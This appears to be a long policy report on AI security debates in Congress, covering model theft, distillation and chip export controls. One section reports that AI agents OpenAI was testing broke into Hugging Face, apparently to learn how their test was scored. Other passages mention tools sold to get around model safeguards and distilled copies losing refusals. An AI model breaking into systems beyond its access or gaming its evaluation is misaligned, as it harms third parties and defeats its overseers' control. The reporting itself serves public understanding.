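Language models can also find weaknesses in software, including the software that AI systems run on. Ogles said that, until recently, skilled researchers needed months to find a serious unknown flaw in widely used software. He said the developer of the most advanced model for finding such flaws had judged it too dangerous to release publicly and had shared it with about 50 large companies so that they could fix their products first.

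Whether this helps defenders depends on how fast they make repairs, because they have to fix each flaw and get every customer to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Lohn told the 2022 hearing that patching had more room for improvement than discovery, and Cable's figure that 6% of the flaws have been fixed so far suggests that it still does. Cable thought software makers should run frontier models on their own products so that a small water utility wouldn't have to. Sandra Joyce of Google wanted federal grants to pay for expertise in such places. She also said criminals could buy tools that get around models' safeguards for as little as $99 a month.

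Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was more concerned about the government's own use of AI. He pointed to false legal citations and an AI mistake that, according to EFF, had sent Homeland Security recruits into the field without proper training. Errors like these can happen without an attacker, but an agency that cannot catch them is also unlikely to catch errors that an attacker has planted.

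President Trump's June executive order directs the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon to set up the classified tests of hacking abilities and the voluntary scheme for early government access to models. Ogles wanted CISA, the civilian cyber agency, to turn what it learns into practical guidance and repairs for companies that run critical infrastructure. Democrats called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1.

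They have a point, because the companies most likely to volunteer are probably the ones already cooperating. Chinese developers are unlikely to take part, even though American companies download their models. Early access would be especially useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. Also, the order as Ogles described it is about how well a model can attack other systems, and a model that does badly on that test could still have a backdoor.

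### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, one of the main places where developers download models. Delangue had told Congress three years earlier that the platform held more than 200,000 open models and 50,000 datasets, with 5,000 models added in the previous week. An intruder who altered those files could reach many developers at once.

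The breach supports Lohn's point that shared resources are only as secure as their host. He had mainly worried about hosts in China, but this host was an American company, and the agents belonged to another American company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. A human attacker with the same access might instead try to corrupt models. Hashes would help if developers published them somewhere other than the host, because an intruder who could change a model could also change a hash stored beside it.

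Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due on 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* page lists testimony from Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Paul Ohm of Georgetown's law school and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos. METR and Apollo Research test how AI agents behave, while Dragos protects industrial systems that such agents could attack, such as power plants.

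House members had already proposed two bills in July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. A separate bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. An order to halt a model could work on a company's own servers, but it would be hard to enforce against copies already downloaded. The audits might catch a dangerous agent before a test like OpenAI's, but as Reuters describes the bill, they would cover the developers' models and not the security of the sites that host them.

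## How can AI models be stolen or copied, and what would protect them?

On 16 April 2026, Ro Khanna asked three witnesses before the House Select Committee on China whether distillation was the most serious way for China to obtain advanced AI models illicitly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it "certainly a major issue" but ranked access to computing power alongside it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to model weights, which he said the United States could not protect if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said AI researchers kept telling him that China's rapid progress came from distillation and American chips. The exchange appears in the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During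 Hearing* (2026).

The witnesses described different kinds of loss. A company that guards its weights perfectly can still lose much of its advantage through its customers or staff.

### Weights, trade secrets and answers

| What the attacker takes | How | What the attacker gains | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Breaks into the servers or recruits an insider | The whole model, ready to run or retrain | Few copies, few people with access, limits on outgoing data |
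| Trade secrets | Hires an employee or copies documents and messages | Know-how for building models or chips | Vetting staff and restricting what each person can see |
| A model's answers | Opens accounts and sends millions of questions | Training data that passes on some abilities | Checking customers and watching for suspicious use |

Six days after that hearing, Helen Toner explained these differences in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a three-terabyte file in under seven hours. If the company capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the theft would take about five weeks, giving staff time to notice.

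A cap like that is useless against the theft of a trade secret, which may be a single sentence about how to train a model. Engineers need to know such secrets to do their jobs, and they remember them when they move to a competitor. A thief can run a model with stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled people to use a stolen training method.

Toner listed three known thefts. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Much of the stolen material was about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

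None of these was a theft of a leading model's weights. But Mahmood (2026) told the Select Committee in a written statement, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that insiders believe hostile states regularly steal such weights. His source is a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and a belief among insiders is weak evidence. However, a competent spy would try to leave no trace, so the lack of a public case is not very reassuring either.

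Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to ordinary questions, so the copier doesn't need to break in. Google does this with its own models to make the smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash series. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other ways a strong model can help train a weaker one. The strong model can clean up training data, reveal its reasoning steps, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Grading is particularly useful for tasks such as translating a large program into another coding language, where checking the result takes a capable model.

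Better protection for the weights does not stop distillation, because the weights never leave the American company's servers. But the copier gets less than it would by stealing the weights. It must already have a model of its own to train, and that model learns only the abilities that the copier's questions bring out.

### Was DeepSeek "straight-up stealing"?

A House Judiciary subcommittee debated the copying of AI models on 7 May 2025, less than four months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). Benjamin Jensen of CSIS said Chinese firms had collected answers from American models without permission and used them to build their own models for millions of dollars instead of a billion. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked whether DeepSeek's progress came from local innovation or theft, and Jensen answered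 that it was "straight-up stealing".

Toner replied that the public evidence suggested distillation, which many American developers also use, was one small part of how DeepSeek built the model. She said the company's engineers "were genuinely innovating here" and that underrating them would not help the United States. Her account fits the technology better, because a developer can't learn how to train a model efficiently just by collecting another model's answers. This does not excuse DeepSeek if the company broke OpenAI's terms of service. Both Toner and Jensen called distillation a legal grey area.

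They also differed about remedies. Jensen wanted Congress to update intellectual property law to cover distillation, and to consider treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, which could bring them tax credits for better security. He also wanted spies to collect evidence that the government could declassify and use in court, and in extreme cases to sabotage the worst offenders. Collecting evidence for court is worth trying. Sabotage would invite China to sabotage American laboratories, which have more to lose.

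Toner asked for more cooperation between companies and the government on security, research into highly secure data centres and chips, and legal freedom for companies to vet staff and work together on defence. She said these measures were compatible with openness about a model's risks. A company can give test results to officials through a secure channel, or let an auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing how it built the model.

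John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more worried about disclosure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, would have made some companies tell the government how they protected their model weights. Villasenor said hackers would get into any database of this information and use it to choose targets. That risk is a good reason to keep such a database small and well guarded, but a weaker reason to withhold safety test results.

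He also saw a legal problem with protecting a method that an AI system develops but its makers do not understand. He thought the company should still own the method as a trade secret, but to sue a thief, it would have to describe the method in enough detail for a court to know what the thief took.

Christopher Mohr, who heads a trade association of more than 350 software and information companies, told the subcommittee that American trade secret law was already adequate and that the problem was getting China to respect it. He warned that foreign state funds could finance patent lawsuits to see American companies' secrets during the case. He also asked for cybersecurity help for smaller firms, continued scrutiny of foreign investment, and infrastructure built by trusted suppliers. These measures are sensible protections against spies and hostile investors, but they would not stop a customer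 from recording a chatbot's answers.

### What is the evidence of copying on a large scale?

The evidence improved in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published reports of distillation campaigns. Anthropic's report is the most detailed. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its models' reasoning.

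The companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. But the accusations are good evidence that large-scale distillation takes place, because they are specific and three rivals have reported similar behaviour. It is much less certain how much distillation helps.

CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and another that one stage of R1's training used 6.4 billion. It says each of the three companies' shares would be larger than R1's data "by orders of magnitude". But an equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, and the actual split was very uneven, with MiniMax sending about four-fifths of the messages. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the answers went into training.

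The best test of how much the copied answers help would be to train the same model twice, once with them and once without. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that well-run firms would not go to the trouble of copying answers if it didn't help them. That is reasonable, but firms might go to that trouble even for a modest benefit.

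Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and Mahmood thought independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce so steady a gap. (Senator Slotkin put the gap at 6 to 12 months in the Senate Armed Services Committee's May hearing.) But researchers in both countries read the same published papers, and a steady shortage of chips could also keep the gap steady. Mahmood also wrote that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

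DeepSeek's researchers denied the central charge in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published their paper on R1. They said the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had been trained on web pages containing some text by those models. That could explain why the underlying model often identifies itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood cited against the company. The denial does not cover Anthropic's 2026 accusations, which concern later activity and a different American model.

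Some Chinese specialists have been less defensive. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote in April that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. Neither spoke for the companies that Anthropic named.

### Copying at the April hearing

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report the House Select Committee on China published on the day of the hearing, found that China was extracting abilities from American models "through industrial-scale fraud". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, emphasized this, but the witnesses spent more of their time on chips, manufacturing and energy, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that represents domestic producers.

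Their written statements differ in emphasis in the same way. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) opened with China's effort to build every layer of the industry, from chips to applications. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026) called computing power the most important constraint and addressed distillation in the fourth of his six recommendations. He wanted the FBI to work with AI and cloud companies to find, prosecute and shut down those who pay for large numbers of automated accounts. Mahmood, who wrote the most about copying, also wanted $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI.

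### Do a model's safeguards survive copying?

Emil Michael raised the theft of American models with senators in May 2026. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June he told a conference that companies had a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. A company that follows this advice may still have no control over a copy of its model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole runs, considers distillation dangerous partly because the copy can lose the original model's safeguards.

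A copied model loses safeguards because the copier never receives the filters on the company's servers. If the original model refuses a question about a virus, the copier can also delete that exchange and train on the useful answers.

Not every distilled model will help a terrorist. If the people copying a model keep its refusals in the training data, the distilled model will learn some of them, and they can add safeguards of their own. The original model's refusals also keep its most dangerous answers out of that data. But general skill in biology or programming may carry over and be useful for causing harm. Stolen weights are more dangerous, because the thief has all the model's knowledge and can train away the refusals.

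At the April hearing, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic had been with Mythos, the model that finds software flaws. Alperovitch answered that China already requires its researchers to report such flaws to the government before making them public. So if a Chinese laboratory built a similar model, the government might be the first to learn of the flaws it found.

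### How strong does the protection of weights have to be?

Toner told the Senate that a 2024 RAND study had found many improvements that leading companies could make immediately, and others that needed years of investment. In that study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues set out five security levels. Each higher level adds measures to those of the level below and is designed to stop a more capable attacker.

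| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for the operation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as strong logins and prompt updates |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Thorough use of ordinary corporate security |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Up to $1 million | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, checks on insiders |
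| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million | Isolated systems and strict limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built secure hardware, government help |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, such as a device that lets people use a model while keeping its weights locked inside.

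Outsiders must rely largely on laboratories' own statements to judge which security level they have reached since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter security that it said was aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. These measures were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders, which puts them at roughly the third level of RAND's scale at best. Mahmood's answer to Khanna a year later, that the country could not keep a determined China from the weights, fits this estimate. But neither statement is an outside audit, and a company that had reached the fourth level might have reasons not to say so.

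RAND's attacker budgets may also be out of date because they are based on what human teams can do. AI models that find software flaws could let a small gang attempt attacks that once required a state's resources. Companies may therefore need stronger protection to stay at the same security level.

### Should the government set a minimum standard?

Nicholas Andersen, a former federal cybersecurity official, told the House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 that the country had no minimum security requirements for companies building advanced models. He wanted the government to treat these companies as critical infrastructure and thought the security rules for defence contractors could be a guide. The NDAA now contains some AI security requirements, but they concern the Pentagon and its suppliers.

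Jensen cautioned that every extra dollar spent on lawyers and compliance was a dollar not spent in the laboratory, and that voluntary sharing of information could become "voluntold", or compulsory in practice. Darrell Issa, the California Republican in the chair, raised a similar objection with Andersen, a former Marine, saying that soldiers who wear every piece of armour available cannot move fast enough to do their job. Andersen agreed that protection should suit the risk.

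The comparison fits research. Scientists on an isolated network cannot easily look something up or try an outside tool, and a developer that works this way may fall behind one that does not. That burden would be hard to justify for a start-up with an ordinary model, but much easier for a handful of models that could disable a power grid, especially if the same rule binds all their developers. Issa suggested that companies that get chips denied to America's rivals should, in return, have to work with the government to protect what they build.

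How to protect secrets from insiders is a harder question. Mahmood wrote that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. Issa said one disloyal person could give the secrets away. Toner accepted that the risk was real for a small fraction of researchers, but said that more than 85% of Chinese AI researchers trained in the United States were still in the country years later, and that foreign talent was one of America's biggest advantages over China.

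A rule against Chinese-born staff would deprive American laboratories of many of their best people, and it would not stop an American from selling secrets. Toner wants companies to vet and monitor the people who handle the most sensitive material, which is slower than a ban but more likely to work. State employment laws may discourage companies from doing this.

### Sharing warnings about suspicious customers

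A company that bans a fraudulent account often sees only part of a copying campaign. The same copier may reach Claude directly, through Amazon's cloud service, and through resellers that CNAS calls transfer stations. The resellers sell Chinese customers access to blocked American models and mix distillation requests with ordinary ones. Amazon promises its customers that it will not share their questions with the model's developer. That promise matters to a hospital or a bank, but it can also keep Anthropic from detecting a copier.

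The companies already exchange some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Meserole later complained to the House that their lawyers worry about antitrust cases. Toner wants the Justice Department to say that companies may cooperate on defence. CNAS asks for the same, along with guidance on a separate law that restricts what providers may disclose about customers.

CNAS also proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. If two companies held the same hash, they would know they had received the same prompt, without showing each other what the customer wrote. But changing one word normally changes the whole hash, so a copier could vary its wording automatically to avoid a match. Companies would need a method that also catches near matches, but near matches can implicate innocent customers.

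Government help would be most valuable where companies have the least information, such as on which state or firm is behind a set of accounts. The National Security Agency could tell them this, and a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 promised such help in general terms. CNAS suggests sharing most of this information in unclassified form, since few AI companies have staff with security clearances.

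### Is distillation a crime?

Whether it is illegal to copy a model by training another on its answers, known as distillation, depends on what the copier did. Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract. According to CNAS, using false identities to open accounts may be wire fraud and may also break the law against unauthorised computer access. A trade secrets case looks harder to make. Toner thinks distillation could count as taking secrets improperly if it recreates a rival's training data, but a company may struggle to persuade a court that answers it sold to a customer were secret.

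Congress has started with penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced on 15 April 2026 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the State Department publish a list of offenders, require officials to decide whether to add them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and authorise financial sanctions.

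The blacklist alone may not stop much. The Commerce Department does not currently count answering questions over the internet as an export, so an American company could probably keep serving a blacklisted firm. CNAS wants a presidential order to forbid such service and a second law, the Remote Access Security Act, to close the gap permanently. Even then, resellers can reopen under another name, and one of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of getting banned as an ordinary business expense.

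Broad penalties could also hurt innocent people. Academics use distillation in research, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to build Olmo 3, an American open-weight model. CNAS limits its definition to large-scale, unauthorised copying for a foreign adversary, which would exclude that work. But an American company might download an open-weight Chinese model without knowing that its developer had trained it on Claude's answers. A law should punish the developer that used false accounts, not everyone who later builds on the model.

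Toner mainly objects to giving distillation too much attention. If a company moved staff from looking for Chinese hackers who use its models to looking for people who copy the models, the country could end up less safe. She would rather improve the monitoring that catches both groups and press companies to protect their weights, which customer screening will not do.

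## Can the United States secure the supply of AI chips and control where they go?

A thief with a stolen model still needs chips to run it, and a company that copies a rival's model needs many more to train the copy. Congress wants American companies to have a secure supply of AI chips, but Taiwan makes most of the leading ones. Congress also wants to keep those chips away from China.

### From a design to a data centre

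An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone uses it, and at most stages a few companies do nearly all the advanced work.

| Stage | What happens | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits in software | American firms, above all Nvidia |
| Equipment | Toolmakers build the machines that print circuits on silicon wafers | ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced printing machines; American and Japanese firms lead in many other tools |
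| Fabrication | A factory turns the wafers into processors over several months | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung of South Korea far behind |
| Memory | Stacks of fast memory hold the model's weights close to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC in Taiwan |
| Servers | Manufacturers build the units into computers for data centres | Taiwanese and American firms |

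The United States can build a factory for one stage of chip production but depend on other countries for the next. If a plant in Arizona makes the processor but a plant in Taiwan packages it, a blockade of Taiwan would still cut off the supply of the finished chip.

On 15 April 2026 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from Charles Wessner of CSIS, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council and Jason Grebe of Intel. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026) reports that 70% of chips are made outside the United States. That figure covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and phones, so it understates US dependence on other countries for leading AI chips.

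Oxman, whose group represents 80 technology companies, said it would be "a disaster for manufacturers" if a tax credit for chip factories expired at the end of 2026. He also wanted faster permits for factories and data centres. Grebe wanted faster approval of the special chemicals that factories use, and said Taiwan, South Korea and Japan handle these approvals better. Ramzanali wanted public research money to go to work that neither a single company nor the whole industry would do alone.

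Grebe also asked for tariff exemptions for chipmaking machines that nobody makes in the United States. The case for this is strong, because a tariff on such a machine protects no American producer and raises the cost of the factories that the tax credit is meant to encourage. But none of these measures would reduce reliance on Taiwan soon, because an advanced chip factory takes years to build and more time to run well.

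### Counterfeit and tampered hardware

Foreign hardware may also be counterfeit or tampered with. A counterfeit part is usually an old or inferior one relabeled as something better, and the main danger is that it will fail. A tampered part works normally but contains an addition such as a backdoor that lets an outsider disable the part. A buyer can test whether a part does what it should, but it is much harder to rule out that it also does something else. The same problem applies to the weights of a downloaded model.

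An attacker could disrupt AI chips by tampering with other equipment in a data centre. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 that data centres often use Chinese power inverters, transformers, optical parts and servers that someone could compromise or control remotely. In his written statement, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) asked the committee to put the Commerce Department's powers over foreign communications technology into law and direct the department to use them on data centres. He did not cite a case of such tampering, but the risk still deserves attention because one inverter can cut power to many chips.

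Congress has so far addressed only small parts of the problem. The House version of the NDAA would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese chips made on silicon carbide, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Silicon carbide chips mostly control electrical power and do not run AI models. The provision is meant to support American producers as well as improve security. A funding bill that the House passed in January would make four agencies, including Commerce and NASA, review supply-chain risks before they buy computer systems, according to Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026). Both measures deal with where a part comes from, so neither would help a buyer find a backdoor in a part that someone altered on the way from a trusted supplier.

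### Is compute what holds China back?

The House Select Committee on China titled its April 2026 report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. At a hearing the same day, Dmitri Alperovitch argued that chips were what China most needed to buy or steal. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Alperovitch, 2026), he reasoned that both countries have money and talented researchers, and that large models trained on general data routinely beat smaller ones trained on specialised data, so the country with more computing power should build the better models. He quoted the founder of DeepSeek, who said his company's problem had "never been funding" but the embargo on high-end chips.

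Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer. He also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

Huawei may be doing somewhat better than that. A former congressman who opposes new controls writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 in the same period a year earlier. If each is equivalent to between an eighth and a fifth of a leading Nvidia chip, a full year of shipments at that rate would equal about 143,000 to 229,000 Nvidia chips. Most of that range is above the top of the estimate Feith cited,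 but even 229,000 is about 3% of the American figure.

Kyle Chan, who testified beside Alperovitch, thought controls only delay China. Alperovitch could agree and still support them. He expects AI systems to start speeding up their own improvement at some point, and thinks the country that gets there first may never lose its lead. If he is right, a few years' delay could decide the race. If AI improves more steadily, the delay is less useful, and it matters more that controls give Chinese firms a reason to buy from Huawei.

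Feith denied that controls drive China towards self-reliance. He pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable American controls. That is good evidence that Beijing wants its own industries anyway, but it does not rule out that controls affect how fast China builds a chip industry.

How long the controls can delay China depends heavily on chipmaking machines. According to Alperovitch, China imported a record $51.1 billion worth in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016. The American share of those imports fell from 23% to 9%. He cited this decline as a reason to bring allies into the controls, but the same figures imply that direct imports from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. Feith added that American firms also sell to China from factories abroad, so their total sales may be higher. American toolmakers have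 therefore been helping China make chips even as they lost market share to Dutch and Japanese rivals.

### What did DeepSeek prove?

Having more chips is still an advantage, although DeepSeek's R1 model led many people to think that a Chinese company could do without the best ones. DeepSeek's engineers did innovate, as Helen Toner told the House, and better methods reduce the number of chips a given model needs. But an American laboratory can use the same methods, and with more chips it can train a larger model or run more experiments.

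DeepSeek may also have had better chips than the rules allowed. The Select Committee concluded in an earlier report that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, R1 is evidence that restricted chips get past the controls, and it does little to show that chips do not matter. The founder said his company needed "twice the computing power to achieve the same results" as foreign rivals. He had a reason to play up his difficulties, since they made the achievement look greater, but he probably would not have mentioned the embargo if it had made no difference.

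Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the other side, telling reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China and that Nvidia should offer it competitive chips, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a private meeting with him that day because he did not consider Huang an objective source. Huang has a large financial stake in the question. But nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, so neither his claim nor the claim that controls held China back can be tested directly.

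### How do chips get to China in spite of the rules?

In most of the smuggling cases Alperovitch described, a front company outside China buys the chips and then sends them on to China. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with shipping 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. A month later it announced an investigation into exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of the more powerful H100 and H200 chips.

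In the largest case, which became public in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two other men with a scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the servers allegedly left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and went on to China in unmarked boxes. Inspectors who came to check on the servers allegedly found replicas. No court has yet tested these allegations.

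Alperovitch and Feith both described this as a $2.5 billion scheme. According to Exame, that is what the intermediary company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at about $510 million. The total value of diverted servers may well have been much larger, but the $2.5 billion figure measures the company's purchases.

Prosecutions cannot show how much smuggling there is, because they cover only people who were caught. Feith cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's computing power. If the median is right, smuggling increased China's computing power by half. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and little of the smuggling has been traced.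 The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### What Huang told the Senate about Megaspeed

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after the White House intervened. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned him under oath about Megaspeed.

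Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was involved, but that when Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

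Teter did this in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Huang testified that he learned of the listing only later and could not remember when. So when he spoke to Bloomberg, either he did not know that his lawyers had stopped sales to a major customer, or he knew and made the statement anyway. House members said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he was not.

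Huang's broader point was that "no company alone can stop smuggling", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest anyone, but it can refuse to sell to a buyer who won't open the boxes, as it eventually did with Megaspeed.

### Legal ways round the controls

Some Chinese companies apparently got advanced chips without smuggling them. Since 2022, American rules had barred sales of these chips to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration made that ban part of a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing four months later. Feith told senators that the lapse in enforcement appeared to have let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in places such as Singapore buy servers full of Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.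 On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that such sales needed a licence. Feith wanted the department to tell Congress what had been shipped and to whom.

Other companies rented chips instead. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, without the hardware entering China. Alperovitch gave the example of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which planned to use Blackwells there. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it was partly to serve this business that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China.

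A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting out computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres are counted together towards this limit. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.

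The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a thousand trillion operations a second each, 750 chips would take more than four years to complete the 10^26 operations that Jason Matheny once proposed as a threshold for reporting a training run. So a company that stays under the limit cannot train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. It could still run an existing model for many customers. It might also be able to rent separate blocks of chips at unconnected sites, but that would be a poor way to train one large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

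The rule also makes Huang's defence about customers' customers harder to use. If a data centre won't tell its supplier who its clients are, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A court might strike the rule down, however. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A company that loses a large customer has a strong reason to sue, so it would be safer for Congress to grant the power explicitly.

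### What may Nvidia sell to China?

The government has changed its policy several times on which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. In December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia still may not sell its Blackwell or newer Vera Rubin chips to China.

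Feith said China had not received any H200s by April 2026. He thought some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others might be waiting for something better. This weakens Huang's case for selling to China. If Beijing turns down American chips to protect Huawei, offering more of them will do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

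Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia said in November it had stopped selling licensed H200s. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### How far away is the chip?

Replica servers can fool an inspector who only counts servers, but it would be much harder for them to pass a test that requires a response from the chip itself. Location verification is one such test, and it relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

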